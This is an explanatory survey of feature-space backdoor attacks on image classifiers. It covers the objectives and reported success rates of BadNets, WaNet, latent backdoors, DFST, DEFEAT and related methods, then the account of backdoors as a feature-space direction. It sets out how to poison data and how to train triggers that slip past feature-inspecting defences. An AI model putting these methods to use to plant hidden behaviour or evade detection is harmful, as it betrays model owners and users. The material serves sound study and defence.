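# Feature-space backdoor triggers and the account of backdoors as a directional bias

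## What is a backdoor, and what makes its trigger a feature-space trigger?

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that an attacker hides in the model, either during training or by editing its weights afterwards, and that appears only when an input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The model works normally on other inputs, so its owner has no obvious reason to suspect it. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans". IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme on finding and removing them. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) stress that backdoors stay dormant through ordinary testing. They give the example of an intrusion detector whose training data an attacker has poisoned. The detector works as usual until the attacker's own traffic carries the trigger, and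 then lets that traffic through.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a normally trained network misclassifies them. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) distinguishes the two by what the attacker must change. An adversarial perturbation works on an unmodified model, while a backdoor attack requires changing the model and usually the input as well.

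Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

### A patch in the corner

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the simplest and best-known backdoor in *BadNets*, starting with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label of their choosing, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. That corner is always dark in the original images, so an unmodified digit could not trigger the backdoor by accident. They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09%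 of digits with the added pixel.

They then moved to American traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and more than 90% of stickered stop signs came out as speed-limit signs. They also put a real yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

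Stamping a patch is simple arithmetic. Write x for the clean image, p for an image that holds the patch, and m for a mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else. The triggered image is

x′ = (1 − m) x + m p

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives, and where m is 1 the patch replaces it. If m is instead a small fraction everywhere, say 0.1, the same formula lays a faint second picture over the whole image, which is how another early attack, Blend, works.

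In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) define a trigger broadly, as any function that changes an input but keeps it close to the original by some measure of distance, and makes the model output the target class (the label the attacker wants) with high probability. The trigger can therefore be a slight warp of the whole picture rather than a patch, although Abad and colleagues concede that it is not always possible to say by which measure a warp is small.

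Researchers use three figures to evaluate a backdoor attack. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18, a common network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They put a BadNets patch on 150 of the 50,000 training images, a poison rate of 0.3%. Clean accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.7%, the same as for a model trained without poison, and the ASR was 100%. In 2017, Gu and colleagues had remarked that the attack succeeded with only 10% of the data poisoned.

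Neither clean accuracy nor ASR means much without the other. In the same experiments, a subtler patch attack at the same poison rate, on the 100-class version of the dataset, left clean accuracy at 72.7%, against 73.3% for an unpoisoned model. But its ASR was only 3%, so the model had not learned the backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues warn that an attack may look stealthy because it failed, and the warning applies to any claim that a trigger is hard to detect.

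### What happens between the pixels and the label

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly all of the network, turns the image into a list of numbers. The final linear layer, often called the head, turns that list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. In the BadNets digit reader, the list has 512 numbers and the head produces ten scores.

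A list of numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per entry. The space containing a layer's feature vectors is called its feature space (or latent space). Two images with similar features sit near each other in this space, however different their pixels. Adding a trigger to an image moves its point. If h is the clean image's feature vector and the vector δ is the shift, the triggered image sits at h + δ. Scaling δ to length one removes the information about its size and leaves only its direction.

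The head is where a shift becomes a label. It holds a weight vector w and a bias b for every class, and the score of class i is

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Because this is linear, the effect of the trigger separates cleanly from the effect of the picture. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, write it out: whatever the image, the shift changes the target class t's lead over another class j by (w_t − w_j) · δ.

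Suppose a toy network has two features, one for fur and one for metal, and uses the first as its "cat" score and the second as its "truck" score. A photograph of a cat has features (5, 1), so the network classifies it as a cat. A trigger that adds (0, 6) moves the features to (5, 7), and the network now classifies the image as a truck, even though the fur feature is unchanged. A very furry cat at (8, 1) would move to (8, 7) and still be classified as a cat, so an attacker who wants a high attack success rate (ASR) needs a shift large enough to change the classification of even the most resistant images. In a real network, the shift also varies somewhat from image to image. The idea of a backdoor as a single direction depends on how closely these shifts agree.

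Even a plain sticker works through the network's features. In the last convolutional layer of their backdoored traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active if and only if the sticker was in the picture. They then retrained the network for Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user who had downloaded it might, replacing the last layers but keeping the feature extractor, including the sticker-sensitive neurons. The Swedish network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on stickered ones, while a network retrained from a clean original lost only two or three points when the sticker was added. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the sticker-sensitive neurons by multiplying their incoming weights by 20, accuracy on stickered signs fell further, to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean signs fell by less than seven points.

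### What the attacker controls

How precisely an attacker can shape the features depends on what access the attacker has. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists six capabilities that someone attacking a classifier might have, but three kinds of access cover most of the literature on backdoors.

The weakest attacker can only poison data. They put altered images on the web or in a public dataset, and someone else downloads the images and trains a model on them. The attacker can't observe the training.

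An attacker who controls training can do much more. In the BadNets scenario, the victim pays a malicious outside firm to train the model, and the firm can choose the data, the settings and the objective that training minimises. Other attackers control only part of the process. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the attacker tampers only with the code that computes the training loss. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model, but the code creates poisoned examples during training.

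The third kind of attacker edits a finished model and needs no poisoned data. Yu and colleagues cite one such attack that puts a backdoor into a 200-class classifier in 73.3 milliseconds. Flipping a single bit of the stored weights can be enough, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025).

Results from these positions are not directly comparable. An attacker who controls training can add a term to the objective that pushes activations wherever the attacker wants, while a data poisoner can influence them only through training examples. Tajalli and colleagues therefore decline to rank their ten attacks.

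Data poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker can change the labels. BadNets is a dirty-label attack. Its poisoned stop sign is labeled "speed limit", so anyone who looks through the training set can see that the label is wrong. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps a label that fits it. NIST treats this as a restriction on the attacker, who has to teach the network the backdoor using images that look exactly like their labels.

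The clean-label restriction can make an attack less effective, but not on every dataset. At a poison rate of 0.3%, Tajalli and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 33% for the clean-label attack Narcissus on CIFAR-100, compared with nearly 100% for the BadNets patch. On Tiny ImageNet, Narcissus reached 99% and the patch 94%.

One way to make a clean-label poison work is to match images in feature space. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) alters a correctly labelled picture of the target class, too slightly for a person to notice, until its activations resemble those of a different picture with the trigger patch on it. The altered picture still looks like an ordinary example of the class, but training on it in effect exposes the network to the patch.

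### Three meanings of "feature-space"

Saha and colleagues' poisons work in feature space, but the trigger that activates the backdoor in the trained model is a visible square of colours. Whether this counts as a feature-space attack depends on how an author uses the term, which has at least three meanings.

The most common definition of a feature-space trigger concerns the trigger's form. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) calls a fixed pattern, such as a yellow pad, an input-space trigger, and a transformation of the image, such as a warp or a change of artistic style, a feature-space trigger. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020), whose trigger makes any photograph look as if it was taken at sunrise or sunset, gives a formal version: an attack is feature-space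 if the difference between the triggered and the clean input is not a constant. Read literally, this definition covers nearly every trigger. Placing a patch p on an image x through a mask m changes the image by m(p − x), which depends on the pixels under the patch. The BadNets digits are an exception because their corners, where the patch goes, are always black. Cheng and colleagues count the older pixel attacks as instances of their definition. The formal version therefore fails to separate style changes from patches, while the informal version does separate them.

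Other authors call an attack feature-space if the attacker optimised the trigger, or the poisoned examples, to produce particular activations inside the network. Saha and colleagues' poisoned examples fit this usage. A warp that the attacker chose only because people fail to notice it fits Wang and colleagues' usage but not this one.

In the remaining sense, a feature-space trigger is one designed to be hard to detect in the model's feature space. Poisoned examples often form a separate cluster there, which a defender can look for, so some attacks try to spread the triggered activations among the clean ones. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) traces the field from visible triggers, to triggers that people cannot see, to attacks like these, whose triggers are also inconspicuous inside the model.

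Researchers use different meanings of "feature-space trigger", so they classify the same attack differently. Wang and colleagues class WaNet, which warps the image slightly, as a feature-space attack, as do Yu and colleagues, but Tajalli and colleagues class it as an imperceptible input-space attack. Yu and colleagues class Adaptive-Patch as an input-space trigger because it pastes a set of patches on the image, even though it was designed specifically to keep triggered examples from clustering in feature space. The claim that "feature-space triggers evade detection" can therefore mean different things, depending on which kind of trigger the author tested.

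The most useful definition of a feature-space trigger is a trigger that an attacker has designed or optimised for its effect on a network's internal activations, whatever it looks like in the input. Such a trigger is implicit in the sense that its internal effect defines it, rather than a fixed visible pattern, so two images may carry the same trigger without sharing any altered pixels. A warp or a style counts if the attacker chose or tuned it for that effect. Some of these attacks also hide the triggered inputs' activations among clean ones, but others don't.

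### The trigger still comes in through the input

A feature-space trigger is still present in the pixels. The extractor computes features only from the image, so two images with identical pixels have identical features. Some feature-space triggers change far more of the image than a sticker does. The sunset style alters almost every pixel. It escapes notice because sunsets are normal, but anyone who has the original can compare the two images and see the change. The patch that Saha and colleagues reveal at test time covers less than 2% of the image and is fully visible.

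The attacker doesn't have to put the trigger in the input. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that need control of both the training data and the test data, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built what they call semantic backdoors, whose triggers occur in ordinary inputs. One of these makes the model rate every review that mentions a certain name as positive. The trigger is still part of the review's text, but someone other than the attacker writes it.

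The exception is an attacker or experimenter who can write to the activations while the model runs. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) did this to backdoored image models. They added the average shift that a trigger causes to the activations of clean images, and the models then assigned many of those images to the target class, even though the images contained no trigger. This worked for BadNets patches and for subtler triggers. The method is informative as an experiment but makes little sense as an attack, because someone who can rewrite a model's activations as it runs can already control its output without a backdoor.

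## How is a backdoor planted through feature space?

A plain poisoning attack ignores the network's features. Write L(x, c) for the classification loss, a number that is small when the network confidently gives image x the label c and large when it doesn't. As before, x′ is the triggered version of an image x and t is the target class; y is the image's true label. A network that trains on BadNets-style poison minimises, over the whole training set,

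L(x, y) + L(x′, t)

The left term keeps clean accuracy high, and the right term ties the trigger to the target class. To satisfy both, training has to find a shift in feature space that the trigger can cause, but the attacker does not choose which shift.

Feature-space attacks let the attacker influence the model's internal activations. Some choose the trigger or the poisoned images so that the activations fall in a particular region of feature space, and others add a term to the objective that acts on the activations directly. Researchers developed most of these designs between 2019 and 2022. The designs differ mainly in how much access the attacker needs.

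### Poisoned images that match the trigger's features

Saha and colleagues built their hidden-trigger attack for a common situation. A victim downloads a network already trained on a large dataset, keeps its feature extractor, and trains a new final layer on pictures from the web, some of which the attacker has supplied.

Let h(x) be the feature vector that the extractor computes for x. The attacker starts with a picture a from the target class and a picture s from another class, the source class, and pastes the trigger patch onto s to get s′. One pair in the experiments had slot machines as the source and Australian terriers as the target. The attacker then searches for a poisoned image q that minimises

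‖h(q) − h(s′)‖², while |q − a| < ε at every pixel

Minimizing the squared distance moves the poison towards the patched slot machine in feature space. The small limit ε keeps the poison looking like the terrier, so its label fits. When the victim trains the final layer on such poisons, the boundary between the classes moves until features like these fall on the terrier side. The model then tends to classify a patched slot machine as a terrier, even though the victim's data never contained the patch.

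A single poison made this way might work for only one source image, with the patch in one position. Saha and colleagues therefore optimised a batch of poisons together. At every step they drew new source images and patch positions, and matched each poison with a patched image near it in feature space, so that the batch spread over the region where patched source images fall.

The experiment used ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added 100 poisoned images to the 800 clean ones in each target class. The resulting two-class networks classified 98.2% of clean images correctly but only 43.7% of patched source images, and assigned the other 56.3% to the target class. BadNets poisons, which have a visible patch and the wrong label, had about the same effect, with 42.4% of patched images classified correctly.

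The attack was weaker when the network had more classes. In a 20-class network, the ASR was 69.3% for images from a single source class. It fell to 30.7% when the attacker tried to move images from all other classes into the target class, with clean accuracy at 88.5%. Saha and colleagues attributed the drop to the variety of patched images, which a small set of poisons can't fully represent. In a 1,000-class network, the ASR was 36% with 400 poisons and 63% with 1,000.

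The attack also depends on the extractor not changing after the attacker makes the poisons. Saha and colleagues used the same network, AlexNet, to make the poisons and as the victim model. In a version of the experiment that matched features at an earlier layer, retraining three layers instead of one weakened the backdoor, raising accuracy on patched images from 50.4% to 64.6%. If the victim trains the whole network from scratch, the features that the poisons imitate don't exist when training starts.

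*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reported that the hidden-trigger attack is ineffective when the victim trains the network from scratch. It introduced the first hidden-trigger attack that works in this setting, using gradient matching. The attacker alters the poisons so that they push the network's weights in the same direction as openly triggered, mislabelled images would. This method still keeps the patch out of the training data, but it no longer targets the activations directly.

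### A trigger that lines up the features

Saha and colleagues gave their patches random colours and optimised only the poisons. *Poison in the Well* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ShadowPrint, an attack that instead optimises the trigger and then poisons the data in the ordinary way.

Their argument is that learning a backdoor involves two jobs. The network has to bring the triggered images together in feature space, and it has to give that cluster the target label. In an ordinary attack the victim's training does both, which takes a lot of poisoned examples. ShadowPrint gets the clustering done beforehand. Its trigger is a pattern the size of the image, which the attacker blends over the whole picture as in the older Blend attack. Working on a stand-in network of their own, the attacker adjusts the pattern to raise

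the average of cos(h(xᵢ′), h(xⱼ′)) over all pairs of triggered images

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. (Feng and colleagues write that they minimise this quantity, but their stated aim is to make the vectors more similar, so the sign looks like a slip.)

The toy network with a fur feature and a metal feature shows how one trigger can do this. A cat at (5, 1) and a truck at (1, 5) have a cosine of about 0.38. If the trigger adds (0, 6) to both, they move to (5, 7) and (1, 11), and their cosine rises to about 0.86. A larger shift would raise it further, because the shift they share would outweigh their differences.

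The clustering formula doesn't include the target class. The optimisation only gathers the triggered images in one region of feature space, and the victim's network then learns from the poisoned examples to associate that region with the target class. ShadowPrint's trigger therefore resembles an adversarial perturbation, since it already has a strong effect on an unpoisoned network. This also explains how a handful of poisoned images might be enough to plant the backdoor.

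Feng and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and has part of the training data, a black-box attacker has only that data, and a data-free attacker has neither and works with a different dataset. In each case the attacker can alter 0.01% to 0.05% of the training set, or 5 to 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

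The reported attack success rates (ASRs) are high. A ResNet18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 92.0%. When 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, using a trigger the attacker had optimised on a different architecture, clean accuracy was 91.9% and the ASR was 99.9%. A clean-label version of the same attack reached an ASR of 96.2%. The data-free attacker, who prepared the trigger with CIFAR-100, achieved an ASR of 91.3% on the same network and 85.9% on another.

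On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, clean accuracy dropped by roughly three to seven points, although Feng and colleagues describe the loss as no more than 1% in most cases. At the lower poison rate, the attacker altered only about ten of the 100,000 training images. It's hard to see how ten images could lower a network's accuracy by five points, so the baseline and the poisoned networks may have differed in some other way.

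Although the trigger works through the features, the pattern must also be blended strongly enough into the image. The ASR on CIFAR-10 ranged from 20% to 57% when the pattern supplied a tenth of each pixel's value, and was at least 99% when it supplied a fifth.

### Warping the whole picture

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as the trigger, rather than adding anything foreign to it. Nguyen and Tran reasoned that people notice an object that doesn't belong more easily than a small distortion.

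The attacker creates a warping field M, which specifies where in the original image to take the colour of each pixel in the new image. To make M, the attacker picks small random offsets at a few points on a coarse grid and interpolates smoothly between them. The attacker uses the same M for every triggered image, x′ = W(x, M), where W applies the warp to the original image x.

Nguyen and Tran found that ordinary poisoning with such images gave high clean accuracy and a high ASR, but that the network had learned the wrong thing. It had picked up faint pixel-level artefacts that the warping leaves behind, and was ignoring the warp itself. When they searched for a small pattern that would set off the backdoor, they found a scattering of dots. So they added a further kind of training example, x*, which has almost the same warp with random noise added to the field, and which keeps its true label.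 The objective, leaving aside how often each kind of example appears, becomes

L(x, y) + L(x′, t) + L(x*, y)

Since x* also contains artefacts, the network can no longer use them as a sign of the target class and has to recognise the attacker's particular warp.

No term in WaNet's loss refers to the activations, so WaNet is a feature-space attack only because of the form of its trigger. Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who has total control over training and hands the victim a finished model, although many papers treat WaNet as data poisoning. The altered examples are only images with labels, so a data poisoner could in principle supply them, but would need many. In the experiments, about a tenth of the training examples had the attacker's warp and a fifth had a noisy one.

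On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.15% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.55%. The network also classified 93.55% of the noisily warped images correctly, which confirms that it was responding to one particular warp and not to warping in general. Eight random fields gave nearly identical results. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, clean accuracy was 79.0% and the ASR was 99.3%.

Nguyen and Tran also tested whether people could see the trigger. They explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to sort original traffic signs from altered ones. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine, compared with 8.7% of signs with a patch. Guessing would have given 50%, so the warp was hard to see but not invisible. Participants sometimes spotted it because a round sign wasn't quite round. The trigger still worked after the images were displayed on a screen and photographed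 with a phone, with an ASR of 96% on 50 pictures.

### Backdoors that survive transfer learning

BadNets damaged the Swedish sign reader built from a poisoned American one, but the attacker could not choose which class the new network would assign to a stickered sign. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed the latent backdoor, an attack that gives the attacker this choice and can target a class that the poisoned network doesn't have yet.

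Transfer learning starts with a large "teacher" network. A user copies its layers into a "student" network, freezes the early ones so that their weights can't change, and trains the rest on a new task. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, an attacker gives a face-recognition teacher a backdoor meant to misidentify anyone with a certain tattoo as Elon Musk. The teacher has no label for Musk, so testing its outputs won't reveal the backdoor. If Tesla later trains a student from that teacher and includes Musk as a class, that training completes the backdoor.

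The attacker begins by retraining the teacher on images related to the future task, with the target class temporarily included. The trigger is a square in the corner of the image, and its position and shape are fixed, but the attacker optimises its colours. The best colours are those that minimise

‖h(x′) − h(a)‖², summed over ordinary images x and target-class images a

Here h stands for the features at a layer that the attacker expects the student to freeze. The attacker then adjusts the teacher's weights to minimise

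L(x, y) + λ‖h(x′) − h̄ₜ‖²

where h̄ₜ is the typical feature vector of the target class and λ sets the balance between the terms. The classification loss keeps the teacher accurate. The other term moves every triggered image to the spot in feature space where clean images of the target class already sit. Finally the attacker restores the teacher's original last layer, which removes the target class from its list of labels.

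The backdoor survives if a stranger's picture with the trigger and a clean picture of Musk have nearly the same features at a frozen layer, because every layer above then gets nearly the same input for both. Whatever the student learns to do with pictures of Musk, it will also do with the triggered picture. A student that recognises Musk accurately will therefore reliably identify the triggered stranger as Musk.

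This attacker needs to train the teacher and collect some pictures of the target, but needs no access to the student's data or training. The attacker also has to guess which layers the student's trainer will freeze. Yao and colleagues point out that teachers usually come with advice on which layers to freeze, and that the attacker can write this advice. Retraining more layers than the advice suggests can disrupt the backdoor, but may reduce the student's accuracy.

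Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, using at most 50 pictures of the target in each. The attack success rate was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. Compared with using a clean teacher, clean accuracy was about a percentage point higher for digits and signs and nearly unchanged for irises, but it fell from 97.4% to 91.8% for faces. Yao and colleagues call accuracy comparable on all four tasks, though a careful user might notice the drop for faces.

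With a single picture of the target, the average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. On traffic signs, 100 triggers made of squares with random colours all gave an ASR below 20%, because training could not bring the features of images containing them close enough to the target's. The attack worked at the last convolutional layer or later, but was much weaker at earlier layers, whose outputs have far more dimensions for the optimisation to match.

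### Forcing the network off simple cues

Cheng and colleagues, who used a sunset trigger, ran into the same difficulty as Nguyen and Tran. During training, a model learns the easiest cue that works, which is often not the trigger the attacker intended.

The DFST attack (short for "deep feature space trojan") assumes that the attacker has the model and the training data and controls the training. The trigger comes from a CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate pictures from one style to another without needing matched pairs. It trains two translators at once, one in each direction, and checks that a picture translated there and back comes out unchanged. The attacker keeps the translator that adds the sunset look. The attacker therefore has to keep a whole network secret, and that network changes different pixels in every picture.

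The attacker first poisons the training data with translated pictures in the ordinary way. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the network learned from this to associate purplish pictures with the target class but learned little about sunsets, and a simple purple filter triggered the backdoor just as well.

"Controlled detoxification" is their way of closing off such shortcuts. The attacker compares the activations for clean pictures with those for the same pictures in sunset style, and picks out the neurons whose activation rises a great deal. Cheng and colleagues describe these neurons as compromised. The attacker then trains a small network G, the feature injector, to alter clean pictures so that they excite those neurons. It minimises

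−c₁A + c₂R − c₃S + c₄L(G(x), t)

where c₁ to c₄ are weights. A is the activation of the compromised neurons, which G should raise. R measures how much the other neurons change, which G should keep low. S is a score for how similar the altered picture looks to the original, and the last term makes sure that the alteration really does produce the target class.

If this succeeds, G has found a simple feature that activates the backdoor, such as the purple tint. The attacker adds G's pictures to the training set with their correct labels and retrains the network, so that the tint alone no longer activates the backdoor. The attacker repeats this process until G can't find another such feature or the computing budget runs out. Cheng and colleagues counted fewer compromised neurons with each round, especially in the early layers, and fewer of the remaining ones could activate the backdoor by themselves.

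ShadowPrint makes the trigger's effect on the features as uniform as possible, so that the victim model learns it quickly. Detoxification spreads the effect over many neurons in deep layers, so that the trigger can't be detected from any single neuron. Any general claim about how feature-space triggers look inside a network has to allow for the different ways these attacks shape its internal response.

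Cheng and colleagues tested DFST on nine classifiers, using 200 test images for each. After the initial poisoning, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was between 97.8% and 98.5%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than before. The lowest ASR was 85.2%, on a face recogniser whose clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 80.7%. A large ImageNet classifier had an ASR of 99.0% and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On the smaller datasets, ASR and clean accuracy both stayed high through the rounds of detoxification.

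However, the sunset style lowers accuracy even in networks with no backdoor. When Cheng and colleagues tested the original networks on the sunset pictures, accuracy was only 55% to 88%. They regard this loss as reasonable because those networks had never seen the style. But it means the trigger was already causing many misclassifications before any poisoning, which a small patch in an empty corner doesn't do.

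### Penalties on the difference between clean and triggered features

An attacker who writes the training objective can also target the features explicitly. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) noted that several defences look for a difference between the features of clean and triggered inputs, and proposed training the network to remove that difference.

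They added a second network, the discriminator, which looks at a feature vector and guesses whether the image behind it had a trigger. The two networks train against each other. The discriminator minimises its own error, L_D, while the classifier minimises

L − λL_D

where L is the ordinary classification loss over clean and poisoned images. Because of the minus sign, the classifier does better when the discriminator does worse. If the training settles down, the discriminator can no longer tell the two kinds of features apart.

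The trigger is a small white square, visible to anyone, in the corner of 5% of the training images. This counts as a feature-space attack only because of what happens inside the network. It shows that hiding a trigger from people and hiding it from a feature-based test are separate problems.

Unusually, Tan and Shokri measured the attack success rate (ASR) of their main attack only after a defender had filtered the training data and retrained the network on what remained. The ASR was still between 74% and 97%, compared with less than 2% for the same white square without the penalty. They did not tabulate clean accuracy next to these figures, so it is hard to say how the penalty affected it.

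Such a penalty can't eliminate the shift in features without defeating the attack. The label changes only because the trigger shifts the features, so without that shift the model would still classify a triggered cat as a cat. At best, the penalty can place the triggered cat's features among those of clean images from the target class, where they won't stand out.

Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, put this destination into the formula. Their network and trigger generator train together to minimise

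L(x, y) + L(x′, t) + α‖h(x′) − h̄ₜ‖² + β · (number of changed pixels)

where α and β are weights and h̄ₜ is the average feature vector of clean images in the target class. The feature term is almost the same as the one in Yao and colleagues' attack. There its purpose was to carry the backdoor into a student network, and here it is to hide triggered images in the crowd.

The last term, which counts pixels, keeps the trigger small. For each image, a generator network computes the probability of raising or lowering every pixel by one step on the 0 to 255 scale, and the attacker samples the trigger from those probabilities. The trigger changes less than 1% of the pixels, each by one step, so no person could see it.

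Zhong and colleagues assume the victim sends data to a commercial training service and gets a finished model back. The service can tamper with the training but can't change the architecture. On German traffic signs, the backdoored model's clean accuracy was 97.61%, compared with 98.06% for normal training, and the attack success rate was 99.87%. On CelebA, clean accuracy was 79.17%, compared with 79.70% for normal training, and the attack success rate was 99.96%. The generator can also make a different trigger for every class, which lets the attacker choose the output at the time of the attack. Using separate triggers hardly changed the results.

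In 2021, Doan, Lao and Li, in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, had placed the feature penalty on the trigger instead of the classifier. Their attacker also has access to the whole model and its training, and solves two problems that depend on each other. The classifier minimises

αL(x, y) + βL(x′, t)

as in ordinary poisoning. Meanwhile a generator, which adds faint noise to each image to produce x′, minimises

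L(x′, t) + R

where R is the distance between the clean images' features and the triggered images' features, taken as two clouds of points. Doan and colleagues measure it with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least amount of movement that would turn one cloud into the other. This is hard to compute when the points have hundreds of coordinates, but easy when they lie on a line. They therefore project both clouds onto the final layer's weight vectors, one class at a time, compare them along each line, and combine the results. These are the directions that matter for the label, so a difference along them is the one most worth removing.

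The terms conflict here too, since the generator must send images to another class while keeping the two clouds alike. Doan and colleagues describe this as an adversarial game between the classifier and the trigger. Alternating between the two networks throughout training hurt clean accuracy on all but the simplest dataset. They solved this by alternating for only part of the training, then fixing the trigger and training only the classifier. They report a clean accuracy of 94% and an ASR of 99% on CIFAR-10, and 57% and 99% on Tiny ImageNet. Both sets of results matched WaNet's in their side-by-side test.

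A year later, Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *DEFEAT*, moved the penalty back to the classifier and spread it over several layers. Their attacker also has full access to the model and its training. The trigger is one faint noise pattern that the attacker adds to every image, and it minimises

L(x′, t) + max(d(x, x′) − ε, 0)

where d is the distance between the two images in pixels. The second part is zero as long as the change stays within the budget ε. The classifier minimises

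β₁L(x, y) + β₂[L(x′, t) + P]

To compute the penalty P, the attacker first attaches a small extra classifier to each of several layers of a clean network, trains it to predict the label from that layer's features, and freezes it. P is the average difference between these classifiers' outputs for an image and for its triggered version. The extra classifiers should therefore still label a triggered cat as a cat, even as the network's own output changes to the target class. DEFEAT keeps the cat's features as close as it can to where they started, whereas Zhong and colleagues move them to the middle of the target class.

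The attack success rate was between 98.8% and 99.98% across three datasets and three architectures. A backdoored ResNet34 had a clean accuracy of 92.25% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.33% for a clean model. The largest drop in clean accuracy in any setting was about two percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues also ran several older attacks under the same conditions, with a tenth of the data poisoned. On that ResNet34, the ASR was 99.86% for the BadNets patch, 99.96% for WaNet, 99.85% for DFST and 99.98% for DEFEAT, and the clean accuracies were all within about a point of each other. When the attacker can poison that much data, a visible square works as well as any of the newer triggers. The case for working through feature space therefore rests on gains other than ASR. ShadowPrint needs very few poisoned images, latent backdoors carry over into networks that the attacker never sees, and the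 attacks with penalties are meant to escape defences that inspect the features.

Most of these attackers show the network the same trigger in training that they use later. The hidden-trigger attack is the exception. The latent backdoor is a partial exception, because the trigger appears in the teacher's training but never in the student's.

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Trigger during training | Trigger at test time | Access needed |
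|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Trigger (Saha and colleagues) | Poisoned images, to match patched images in feature space | Not visible; poisons look like the target class | Visible patch | Part of the fine-tuning data; knowledge of the extractor |
| ShadowPrint (Feng and colleagues) | The trigger, to align the features of triggered images | Pattern blended over the whole image | Same pattern | 0.01% to 0.05% of the training data; a stand-in network |
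| WaNet (Nguyen and Tran) | The network, to respond to one exact warp; no feature term | Slight warp | Same warp | Control of training |
| Latent backdoor (Yao and colleagues) | The patch's colours and the teacher's weights, to match target-class features | Coloured square in the teacher's data; nothing in the student's | Same square | Control of the teacher's training; pictures of the target |
| DFST (Cheng and colleagues) | A style translator, then the network, to ignore simple cues | Sunset style | Same style | Control of training |
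| Adversarial embedding (Tan and Shokri) | The network, to defeat a discriminator that reads its features | Small white square | Same square | Control of training |
| Wasserstein Backdoor (Doan and colleagues) | A noise generator, to bring clean and triggered features together | Faint noise, different for each image | Same kind of noise | Control of training |
| DEFEAT (Zhao and colleagues) | One noise pattern, and the network, to keep features near their clean values | Faint noise, the same for every image | Same noise | Control of training |
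| Entangled features (Zhong and colleagues) | A trigger generator and the network, to match the target class's average features | One-step changes to under 1% of pixels | Same kind of change | Control of training, but not of the architecture |

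## What does it mean to say that a backdoor is a direction?

However an attacker plants a backdoor, the trigger has to shift an image's features far enough to change the label. According to the directional account, a model's trigger shifts the features of nearly every image in the same direction. If so, adding a single vector to a clean image's features would activate the backdoor, and subtracting that vector from a triggered image's features would restore the correct label. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on image classifiers whose triggers they already knew.

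### The average shift

Abad and colleagues estimate the direction from clean images that the backdoored network classifies correctly. They make a triggered copy of each image, choose a layer, and average that layer's features over the clean images and over the triggered copies. If μ is the clean average and μ′ the triggered one, the backdoor direction is

d = (μ′ − μ) / ‖μ′ − μ‖

Each direction describes one trigger at one layer of one network, so anyone who retrains the network has to compute it again. The method also applies beyond backdoors and images. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses the same difference of averages to find directions in language models.

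Since both averages cover the same pictures, d also points along the average of the individual shifts. The shift of a single image x splits into two parts,

δₓ = sₓd + eₓ

where sₓ is how far the image moves along d, and eₓ is its movement at right angles to d. Over the whole set the eₓ cancel out exactly, because d comes from the average. For any one image eₓ can still be large, and then d describes that image's shift badly. Abad and colleagues expect the shifts to have a fairly high cosine with d for a share of images close to the ASR. They offer this as a reasonable assumption rather than a measurement.

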